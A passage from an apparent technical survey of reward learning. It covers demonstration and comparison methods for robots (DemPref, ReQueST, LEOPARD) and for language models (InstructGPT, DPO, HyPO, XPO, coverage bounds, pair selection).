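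Palan and colleagues attribute the setback on the Fetch robot arm to poor demonstrations, since good ones are harder to produce for a robot arm. Poor demonstrations concentrate the prior in the wrong place, and the example above shows how quickly this effect builds when demonstrations agree. The answers to comparisons then have to correct the prior before they can improve the reward estimate. A program produced these demonstrations by optimising the true reward, so demonstrations from a person using a clumsy controller might make the prior even less accurate.

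### Keeping the demonstration in the query

The 2019 version of DemPref can also include a demonstration in its queries, through an option called Iterated Correction. The person ranks the demonstration and two newly constructed clips, and the top-ranked one takes the demonstration's place in the next query. The hovering runs had no such reference clip. If someone had demonstrated a landing, every query would have included it until the person preferred another clip.

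The probability of a ranking, with the clips numbered from best to worst, is

$$P = \prod_{i=1}^{3} \frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{\sum_{j \ge i} e^{\beta R_j}}$$

This treats the person as choosing the best of the three clips and then the better of the remaining two. Three clips have six possible rankings, so a ranking can carry up to 2.6 bits, compared with 1.6 for picking a favourite. In a separate test, the learner learned as much from a ranking of three clips as from a favourite picked from five.

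Palan and colleagues then generated 100 demonstrations and tested the best and the worst. With the worst, ten queries using Iterated Correction worked as well as about 20 without it on Lunar Lander and far more than 25 on Driver. With the best, ten queries matched about 15 without it on Lunar Lander, where the improvement was not statistically significant, and about 20 on Driver. When a demonstration is already excellent, any better clip is likely to resemble it, but the optimiser tends to select clips that differ. Some of the gain from Iterated Correction may also come from the ranking itself, because people using the standard version of DemPref only choose between two clips.

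### Fifteen people and a robot arm

In a user study, 15 people taught a real Fetch robot to reach a goal while keeping its arm low and avoiding a box. Each person used both DemPref without Iterated Correction, with one demonstration and 15 queries, and inverse reinforcement learning, with five demonstrations. In simulation, five demonstrations had brought inverse reinforcement learning about as close to the true weights as DemPref. The researchers trained a policy on each learned reward in simulation, then ran it on the robot with the objects in new positions.

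Participants thought DemPref's robot did the task better and said they would rather use DemPref again (p = 0.02 for both). They did not find it easier to use. Many had trouble steering the arm from a keyboard, but they also had to wait about 45 seconds for the software to construct each query. At that rate, generating the 10 to 25 queries that one demonstration saved in simulation would have taken between 7 and 19 minutes.

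The robots that had learned from demonstrations alone often did not try to reach the goal. Their rewards put too much weight on avoiding the box, which stood closer to the robot in one of the test layouts. The weight was probably too high because the robot could keep clear of the box in the original layout without losing much progress, so the demonstrations did not show how much progress a person would give up to avoid it. A query can present that trade-off directly by pairing a clip that passes close to the box with one that stops short of the goal. The study had no group that used comparisons alone, so the evidence that the demonstration helped comes only from simulation.

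One participant found the queries hard to understand. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, therefore replaced the volume removal criterion with mutual information, which accounts for the person's own uncertainty. They asked people 30 questions per task, half from each method, in random order. Fifteen people did the two simulated tasks and 12 did the task with the real robot arm. On all three tasks, people found the mutual-information queries significantly easier. To save time, the software chose these queries from a set of 500,000 random ones instead of constructing each one. That works if random movements include the behaviour that matters, as they may for a car, but a random set for Lunar Lander might contain hardly any landings.

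Mutual information also gives a rule for when to stop asking. If $c(Q)$ is the cost of a query in bits, the software stops once no query has

$$I(\omega; q \mid Q) - c(Q) \ge 0$$

If the learner asked only queries that it expected to yield at least 0.1 bits of information, for example, it would stop when it was 99% sure of the answer to every query it could ask. This rule covers only uncertainty about things the learner can represent, so a learner without a feature for comfort would stop asking while knowing nothing about comfort.

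### Imagined behaviour from a learned model

DemPref needs someone to supply a dynamics model and features in advance. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), which can learn from raw images instead.

Before anyone gives feedback, an agent acts at random in the environment. A neural network called a world model learns from these recordings to predict the next state from the current state and action. It can then generate clips of events that never happened. The software constructs a clip $\tau$ by maximising

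$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the probability that the world model gives the clip. A large $\lambda$ keeps the clip realistic, and a small one lets it depart further from what the world model has seen. $J$ measures how useful the clip would be, and each round of queries includes one clip for each of four versions of it:

- disagreement within an ensemble of reward models
- high predicted reward, to expose behaviour that the reward model wrongly favours
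- low predicted reward, to collect more examples of unsafe behaviour
- distance from the clips that already have labels

In this method, the person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe instead of comparing clips. The reward model learns to predict the label, and the designer decides how many points each label is worth. Unlike comparisons, labels can be useful even when all the clips look alike. A person who sees only hovering can label it neutral, and the learner can learn from this not to reward it. Reddy and colleagues note that comparisons could replace the labels, but they did not test this.

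Showing people clips with low predicted reward might also help with the problem Freire and colleagues described, where the policy avoids a good state because the reward model underrates it. If the reward model gave landing one of its lowest scores, the software would construct a landing and show it to the person. If the score were middling, the person might still never see a landing.

Reddy and colleagues ran each experiment three times with synthetic labels. In a navigation task, the agent had to reach a goal near the lower left corner of a square and avoid a trap near the upper right. It started in the lower left during training and in the upper right during the test, with the trap in its way. Two simpler methods collected labels on real behaviour, either from the current policy or from random actions. Their agents rarely came near the trap during training, so their reward models detected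 none of the unsafe states. Those agents never completed the test and fell into the trap 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

The clips with high predicted reward revealed another mistake. An early reward model had learned from a few demonstrations that moving up and to the right was good, and it predicted high reward for continuing past the goal, much as the feeding robot's reward favoured pushing the spoon past the mouth. ReQueST's first high-reward clips therefore showed movement to the upper right corner. The labeller marked them neutral, which corrected the mistake before any agent could exploit it.

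ReQueST also did better than both simpler methods in Car Racing, a video game seen from above, because the simpler methods' clips seldom showed the car off the road. Dropping the low-reward clips hurt ReQueST most in Car Racing, while in the navigation task only dropping the disagreement clips hurt it. But when the navigation agent started from the same place in training and testing, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods and sometimes did worse. Labels on real behaviour are at least as useful as labels on constructed behaviour when the real behaviour already covers what the agent will face.

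### The world model needs coverage too

For the navigation task, which gave the most striking result, Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics by hand instead of using a learned world model. They also set $\lambda$ to zero, so the software could place the agent anywhere in the square in one step, including inside the trap. The result shows that asking about states the agent doesn't visit is useful, but not that a learned world model can generate those states. In another test, a classifier trained on the handwritten digits 5 to 9 had to recognise 0 to 4, and constructed images helped a great deal. But the network that constructed the images had already been trained on all ten digits.

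Car Racing is a better test because its world model learned from recordings of random driving. Nobody could understand the first constructed clips, so each clip had to begin from a real recorded state. The best results came from the most realistic setting of $\lambda$, in which every step followed the world model's predictions.

A world model can still make much better use of a rare success than the comparison loop. In Branching, random behaviour reaches the goal now and then, but random queries hardly ever show it. A world model could train on every episode without taking up anyone's time. Once it had learned the last step of the path, the software could include the goal in as many queries as needed.

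If random behaviour never succeeds, the world model, like the policy, has no successes to learn from. A spacecraft that fires its engines at random hits the ground often but rarely touches down gently. A world model trained on its flights might predict a crash every time, or predict soft landings that the game's physics doesn't allow. Reddy and colleagues call the need for a world model the main practical limitation of their method. They suggest retraining the model as the agent improves, or training it on safe demonstrations by an expert.

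### Ranking demonstrations above the agent's behaviour

LEOPARD is the method of Brown and colleagues mentioned earlier, which learns from comparisons while ranking good demonstrations above the agent's behaviour and failed ones below it. It needs neither a dynamics model nor hand-made features. For each recording $\tau_i$ in a ranking, the formula treats the person as choosing it from a set that contains it and everything ranked below it:

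$$P_i = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)} + \sum_{\tau_k < \tau_i} e^{\beta R(\tau_k)}}$$

The main part of the loss is the negative logarithm of the product of all these probabilities. In a comparison, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the winner's probability, and the loser's is 1 because nothing ranks below it. A demonstration has to beat all the agent's recordings at once. With $\beta = 1$ and 100 recordings that each score 0, it needs a score of about 7.5 to win with 95% probability, whereas a clip compared with just one such recording needs about 2.9. Another term penalises sudden changes in reward from one step to the next, which makes the reward easier for the agent to follow.

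Brown and colleagues prove that if the total loss is below $\log 2$, the reward model puts every pair in the right order, because any pair in the wrong order adds at least $\log 2$ by itself. But the total includes every comparison, so with 1,000 of them the average loss would have to be below 0.0007, and people's answers are too noisy for that.

All the feedback in the experiments was synthetic. The good demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, and the failed ones from agents trained on its negative. The researchers first found how many comparisons alone, and how many good demonstrations alone, produced moderately good results. When they combined the two, they used half of each amount, so the mixture did not benefit from extra feedback. The table shows the average true reward over 16 runs, with standard errors.

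| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 ± 574 | −252 ± 2 | −163 ± 20 | 1,510 ± 491 |
| Good demonstrations | 5,020 ± 555 | 580 ± 199 | −34 ± 26 | 3,000 ± 390 |
| Comparisons and good demonstrations | 5,650 ± 386 | 670 ± 116 | −140 ± 50 | 2,630 ± 322 |
| Good and failed demonstrations | 2,870 ± 609 | 883 ± 79 | −169 ± 107 | 754 ± 339 |
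| All three | 3,640 ± 603 | 514 ± 133 | −120 ± 11 | 1,580 ± 296 |

Comparisons alone failed most clearly on Cliff Walking, in which the agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. It loses 1 point per step and 100 for a fall, and earns 5 points for every step it spends at the goal. An episode lasts 250 steps, so an agent that neither falls nor reaches the goal scores −250, almost exactly the average for comparisons alone. If even one of the 16 runs had reached the goal after 20 steps and stayed there, it would have scored 1,130 and raised the average by 86 points, so none of them can have learned to do this. Like the hovering spacecraft, the agents had apparently learned to avoid the cliff but not to reach the goal, even though the labeller had given credit for getting closer to it.

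Good demonstrations solved this problem in most runs, but not all. The Cliff Walking averages exclude runs that scored below −3,000 at any point after the first round, which takes many falls. This removed three of the 16 runs that used only good demonstrations and two of the 16 that added comparisons. It removed none of the runs that used both good and failed demonstrations, and these also had the highest average. (The mixture of comparisons and both kinds of demonstration is ranked first in the paper's text, but not in its table of final scores.) Failed demonstrations may help because they show the agent what to avoid, such as walking off the cliff, but the difference between three bad runs and none could be due to chance.

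On Half Cheetah and Ant, replacing half of the good demonstrations with failed ones made the results much worse. An agent trained on the negative of Half Cheetah's reward would run backwards. Ranking that behaviour last probably teaches the learner little about how to run forwards well, and the learner also had fewer good demonstrations to learn from.

Adding comparisons to good demonstrations made no clear difference. The mixture's average was higher on two tasks and lower on the other two, and the largest gap, on Lunar Lander, was less than two standard errors. No kind of feedback produced a positive average on Lunar Lander, even though this version awards a point for every step the craft spends safely landed, so many of the landers probably failed. The experiment is good evidence that demonstrations can supply a goal that comparisons miss, but much weaker evidence that combining the two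 is better than using demonstrations alone.

### Whether the order matters

Bıyık and colleagues argue that a learner should collect demonstrations before comparisons. If $D$ stands for the demonstrations and $q$ for the answers, the total information about the weights splits into two parts:

$$I(\omega; D, q) = I(\omega; D) + I(\omega; q \mid D)$$

The demonstrations contribute the same amount whenever they arrive. The software can choose better queries if it has already seen them, so the queries should contribute at least as much when the demonstrations come first. This argument is sound for a single query but has a gap for a series, because the software picks each query without planning ahead, and the best query now doesn't always lead to the best series. The argument also assumes that people would give the same demonstration at any time, but someone who had watched the robot repeatedly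 stop short of the goal might choose to demonstrate only the last few centimetres.

In simulations with 15 queries and 100 runs per setting, the weights were consistently but only slightly more accurate when the demonstration came first. Leaving the demonstration out reduced accuracy far more than changing the order did. Order matters little in DemPref because the learner multiplies the probabilities from all the feedback, and a product is the same in any order, so the order affects only which queries are chosen.

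The order of training matters more for neural networks because they can forget. Brown and colleagues tested a common pipeline that learns a reward from demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning, then trains it further on comparisons alone. They tried four settings for how long to train the reward model in each round. With demonstrations only, the best setting averaged 1,780 on Ant and −159 on Lunar Lander. With half as many demonstrations followed by comparisons, the best averages were −766 and −1,720. Having fewer demonstrations may explain part of the drop, but LEOPARD used the same reduced number and its scores fell much less. Brown and colleagues suggest that a reward model can forget what it learned only from the demonstrations, which LEOPARD avoids by training on them in every round.

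## Language models that learn from demonstrations before comparisons

A robot can start the comparison loop by moving at random, but a language model that wrote at random would give people only gibberish to compare. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If it picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, the chance of writing a particular 20-token sentence would be about 1 in $10^{94}$. Language models therefore learn from a great deal of human writing before anyone compares their answers.

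Language models are usually trained in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to example requests, called prompts, and the model learns to imitate these demonstrations. This is behavioural cloning with text in place of movements. In the last stage, people compare answers the model has produced, and the model learns from their choices.

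### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used this sequence to turn the pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Their demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and at most 4.6 bits of information, while ranking nine gives 36 comparisons and at most 18.5 bits.

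The reward model started as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, so it did not have to learn to read from comparisons. The policy also started from the fine-tuned model. Reinforcement learning then trained it on about 31,000 prompts to maximise

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives that answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fine-tuned model, called the reference model. The second term penalises the policy for making an answer much more likely than it was before. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another.

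The answers that contractors ranked came mostly from the fine-tuned model, with some from later versions of the policy. The demonstrations therefore worked much as they did in the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, where people compared clips of an agent that had first learned to imitate a game tester.

The first two stages gave people answers that were good and varied enough to compare. A pretrained model might respond to a request for career advice by writing more requests, because some web pages contain lists of questions. After fine-tuning, it usually tries to answer. It also picks tokens partly at random, so one answer to a prompt may be clear and another may include an invented fact. The model therefore produces some good answers to many prompts before the first comparison, unlike the hovering spacecraft, which never produced a clip of a landing.

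Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred models trained on both demonstrations and comparisons to models trained only on demonstrations. However, Ouyang and colleagues did not test a model trained on comparisons without demonstrations, so their results do not show how much the demonstrations helped the models learn from comparisons.

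### When eight answers are not enough

Even a competent model can produce uninformative queries on a hard prompt. Suppose it solves a maths problem in 1% of its attempts, and a person ranks eight of them. The chance that at least one is correct is

$$1 - 0.99^8 \approx 7.7\%$$

In the other 92.3% of rankings, the person sees only wrong answers. They can still say which one came closest, as contractors did with the cars in Enduro, but they can't show the reward model that a correct answer is better than a nearly correct one. The language model would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. If it succeeded in only 0.1% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in eight would fall to 0.8%.

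*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on this problem that used a reward for producing a desired response instead of human comparisons. Qwen2-7B initially produced the response about 3.5% of the time. It made no progress for 40 training steps, then learned the behaviour. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. At these rates, a group of eight attempts would include at least one success 25% of the time for Qwen2-7B and 4% of the time for Qwen3-1.7B. The models also differ in size, so the starting rate may not be the only cause of the different results.

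A test on a competition maths problem is closer to a controlled comparison. After the researchers trained a model on the correct derivation, reinforcement learning soon raised its accuracy to about 85%. Without the derivation, the same model stalled near 10%. The demonstration made the model produce the right answer often enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen it.

Successes on one prompt can help with another, so the total number of successes may matter more than the rate on any single prompt. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a small model had to learn to switch to a new action after its own attempts failed. The outcome depended on the expected number of groups of attempts that contained a success with the new action. Below a threshold, training strengthened the model's existing habits, but above it the model learned the new action and used it under all the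 rules of the toy world, because the rules shared one mechanism for switching. At a 1% success rate, about 77 of 1,000 groups of eight attempts would contain a success. At 0.01%, fewer than one would.

Researchers disagree about how far reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what it could already do. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarises evidence that trained models solve more problems than their base models when each gets a few attempts, but that the base models often catch up when both get many. This suggests that training mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when only the final answer earns a reward, a large improvement on the base model can take an exponential number of reward queries in the worst case. The worst case may not be typical, and the paper also cites work that found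 new abilities in trained models.

Answers can also be too alike to compare usefully. If a model takes the same approach in 99% of its answers, all eight answers in a ranking will take that approach 92.3% of the time. People can then compare the wording but not the approach, much as they could compare how steady the hovers were but could not compare hovering with landing. Sampling more answers helps only if the model still varies its approach.

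People may also be unable to judge the answers. InstructGPT's training contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally hard, and each contractor independently picked the better answer with probability $q$, they would agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. Agreement of 72.6% would mean that $q$ is about 0.84, and a comparison would carry at most 0.36 bits of information. Some of the disagreement may reflect differences in taste, though. Mistakes that people share, such as preferring a persuasive but wrong proof, are more worrying because agreement would still be high, as it might have been for the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object.

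*Exploratory Preference Optimization* is optimistic on this point, arguing that checking a proof or program is often much easier than writing one. The person checking still has to notice any errors.

### What coverage measures

In theoretical work on language models, coverage compares how often two policies would give the same answer. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, say that the reference model covers a policy $\pi$ with constant $C$ if

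$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C$$

If the reference model gives a correct answer 1% of the time and a better policy would give it 90% of the time, $C$ must be at least 90. A large $C$ means the better policy relies on answers that people will rarely see when they compare the reference model's outputs.

The constant $C$ also limits how much an error in the learned reward can worsen the resulting policy. If $\epsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's answers, the policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount proportional to $C\sqrt{\epsilon}$. With $C = 90$ and a typical error of 0.01, $C\sqrt{\epsilon}$ is 0.9, nearly the whole range of a reward between 0 and 1. A reward model can therefore be accurate on the reference model's answers and still provide almost no guarantee about the answers a better policy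 would give.

Taking the maximum over all answers is a strict standard, because one extremely rare answer can make $C$ enormous. *TailSFT* (2026) instead uses a coverage profile, which measures how much of the good behaviour the model makes much too rare:

$$\Pr_{y\sim\pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

Here $\pi_D$ is the source of the demonstrations, such as the people who wrote them. If the value is 0.2 at $N = 100$, the model is at least 100 times less likely than the demonstrators to produce the answer in one demonstration out of five. Nobody can calculate $\pi_D$ for human writers, so the researchers estimate coverage from pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds. The 7.7% above is pass@8 for a model that succeeds in 1% of attempts.

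*The Coverage Principle* (2025) offers an explanation of why pretraining helps so much. It proves that learning to predict the next token also tends to improve coverage, and that coverage can improve faster than the prediction loss. Two models with similar losses can therefore differ in how often they produce a good answer, and so in how much they can gain from later training.

### Learning from comparisons collected once

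Collecting comparisons takes time and money, so developers often collect them once and reuse them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this without a separate reward model. It treats the policy itself as implying a reward,

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

up to a constant for each prompt, and adjusts the policy until these rewards predict people's choices under the Bradley-Terry model. In its basic form, the policy never produces an answer during training.

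Song and colleagues prove that this makes DPO more dependent on coverage than methods that train a policy against a separate reward model. Their proof uses three possible answers, of which the reference model gives only the first two. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and DPO's implied rewards for those two are both too low by 0.01. The policy then gives each answer only $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90%, of its proper probability. The remaining 10% or so goes to the third answer, which nobody has ever compared. If the policy had produced answers during training, the KL penalty would have discouraged it from giving the third one. (Real language models give every answer some probability, so the third would be extremely rare instead of impossible.)

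Their remedy, HyPO, keeps DPO's fixed comparisons but samples new answers from the policy to calculate a KL penalty, which requires no new labels. They tested it on summarising Reddit posts with two sizes of the Pythia model, using three runs per method and GPT-4 as the judge. The larger model's summaries won 50.5% of comparisons with HyPO and 44.4% with DPO. For the smaller model, the figures were 46.4% and 42.2%. HyPO also stayed closer to the reference model. It therefore limits the damage from missing coverage, but it collects no new comparisons, so it provides no new information about whether unfamiliar answers are good.

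### Collecting comparisons during training

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, studied training in which people or a reward model compare new answers after each update. If the first batch of comparisons is large enough, the updated policy gives good answers more often. The next batch then contains more good answers, so the policy improves again.

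Their analysis uses a measure of coverage based on how much the features of the sampled answers vary. This captures the problem of answers that are too alike, because comparisons can't determine the reward for a feature that never varies. For an error of $\epsilon$, the number of comparisons needed grows as

$$C\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}\ \text{ during training}, \qquad \frac{C}{\epsilon^2}\ \text{ if collected once}$$

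Cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the first number and multiplies the second by 100. The faster rate holds only down to a certain error, because random variation in the comparison answers limits accuracy for a given batch size.

But $C$ appears in both expressions. Even with fresh comparisons, the first batch has to be large enough to contain some information about the better answers. More rounds of comparisons would not help a spacecraft that never lands. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) adds that good initial coverage might not last, because training changes the policy that produces the answers. These changes can also improve coverage.

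Kim and colleagues tested both approaches on the same summarising task with Pythia-1.4B, using five runs and labels from a larger reward model. Performance kept rising when they collected new comparisons in each of five rounds, but it levelled off early and then declined when they reused the first round's comparisons five times. The first approach also used five times as many labels, so the test doesn't show how much of its advantage came from when the labels were collected. A fairer test would have collected five pairs of answers per prompt at the start.

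Kim and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model already tuned to follow instructions, for general conversation. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and the win rate is corrected for length. The model's win rate rose from 32.0% to 41.3% after three passes over a fixed set of comparisons. With fresh comparisons instead, it reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after one, two and three rounds. They do not report how much these figures varied between runs.

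### Whether exploration needs a bonus

The proof in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that a policy's own randomness may not be enough uses an example with only two possible answers, where the reference model hardly ever gives the better one. With constant probability, repeated rounds of DPO remain clearly worse than the best policy for at least

$$\frac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

comparisons. This is about 260 when $\beta = 0.02$ and 134,000 when $\beta = 0.01$. A smaller $\beta$ allows the policy to move further from the reference model, so there is more to gain from the rare answer and more to lose by never finding it.

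The paper's method, XPO, adds a term to DPO that lowers the probability of answers sampled from the reference model, which leaves more probability for other answers. Its guarantee depends on the coverage constant for the best possible source of answers instead of the reference model:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_\mu \max_{\pi,\,x,\,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

In the two-answer example, if a source $\mu$ gave each answer half the time, this constant would be at most 2, no matter how rarely the reference model gives the better answer.

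The experiments used a version of Llama-3-8B and three rounds of comparisons labelled by another model. The table includes the final model from an earlier project that sampled eight answers per prompt and compared the best with the worst.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before comparisons | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| DPO, two answers per prompt | 27.3 | 24.9 |
| XPO, two answers per prompt | 29.4 | 27.2 |
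| Best and worst of eight answers | 31.7 | 23.1 |

XPO beats DPO by about two points on each test, but win rates can vary by three to four points between random seeds, according to the paper. Sampling more answers helped on one test but not the other. Ordinary sampling with two answers produced most of the improvement in every case.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that a learner with a KL penalty doesn't need an exploration bonus. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ is at most $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference model to give any particular answer. With $\beta = 1$ this limit is about 2.7, so an answer that the reference model gives once in 10,000 attempts would remain rare even under the best policy, and a learner that never discovers it would lose little reward.

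Wu and colleagues' bound on total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but it contains the factor $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ this factor is about 22,000, so the result doesn't contradict the example with two answers. Simple sampling works when the policy has to stay close to a good reference model, but it may fail when the policy has to find something very different. They tested their method only in simulations, where it did about as well as more complicated ones.

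A bonus can also fail to cause any exploration. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, studied methods that train the reward model to fit the comparisons while also raising the highest value that any policy could achieve under the KL penalty. They prove that adding this bonus leaves the resulting policies unchanged. The reason is that any reward can be written as

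$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $\pi$ is the best policy for that reward. The comparisons depend only on the first term, because $c(x)$ cancels when both answers have the same prompt. The bonus depends only on $c(x)$. Training can therefore increase the bonus by adding points to every answer, which gives the policy no reason to try a rare one.

This proof does not apply to XPO's term, which acts directly on the policy's probabilities. Li and colleagues propose a bonus that depends on how rare an answer is under the reference model. They report that it led models to sample rare answers more often and generally improved their alignment scores compared with ordinary sampling.

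### Choosing pairs of answers

A model can write many answers to each prompt, so the software can also choose which pairs of answers to have labelled. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues compared one selection method with random choice. The method picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the pairs whose implied rewards differed most. They trained four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, using DPO with fresh answers and AI judges in place of people.

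Selection did not consistently improve win rates, and it made each round take about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that pretrained models already produce such varied and relevant answers that random pairs are informative enough. This would explain why selection seems less useful for language models than for some robots, whose random clips may all show the same failure.

Selection did make the final results of some runs more similar. The table shows how Gemma-2B's average score on general tests changed after training it to be harmless, in percentage points, with standard deviations across runs.

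| AI judge | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| DeBERTa | −12.35 ± 14.08 | −0.39 ± 0.84 |

The large standard deviations come from runs in which the model lost much of its general ability. Using selected pairs prevented these losses, but it helped the other models much less. Win rates alone would not have revealed the problem, because with the weaker DeBERTa judge a model could win over 90% of comparisons while its general ability fell by more than ten points.

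The study is weaker evidence against selection in general. The model can often already predict the answer for pairs whose implied rewards differ most. Oh and colleagues did not test selection by ensemble disagreement or mutual information. Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that standard selection criteria do not suit comparisons. They report that their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones on real and synthetic preference data.

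### Where the comparison with robots breaks down

In InstructGPT's training, each episode ended after the model had answered a prompt and received one score. The model therefore could not collect the same reward repeatedly within an episode, as the Atari agent could on its ladder, but it could still learn to include things in its answers that the reward model overrated.

All answers to a prompt also start from the same situation, as did the four simulated manoeuvres that helped people land the spacecraft. The software can return to the prompt any number of times without a simulator. Each token the model chooses is added to the text, so the model has no physics to learn.

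A competent starting policy also makes the KL penalty useful, because the penalty keeps the language model close to one that already answers most questions sensibly. A penalty that kept a robot close to its initial random movements would stop it from learning the task. The starting policy may also make reward models easier to reuse, because a new language model can start from the fine-tuned model and avoid the incoherent behaviour that misled new robots.

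These advantages shrink when a language model has to act over many steps. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* also tested a real pretrained model, OLMo-3-7B, on its game. The model made sensible individual decisions but could not yet play whole games reliably, so the researchers could not train it by reinforcement learning or count its successes.
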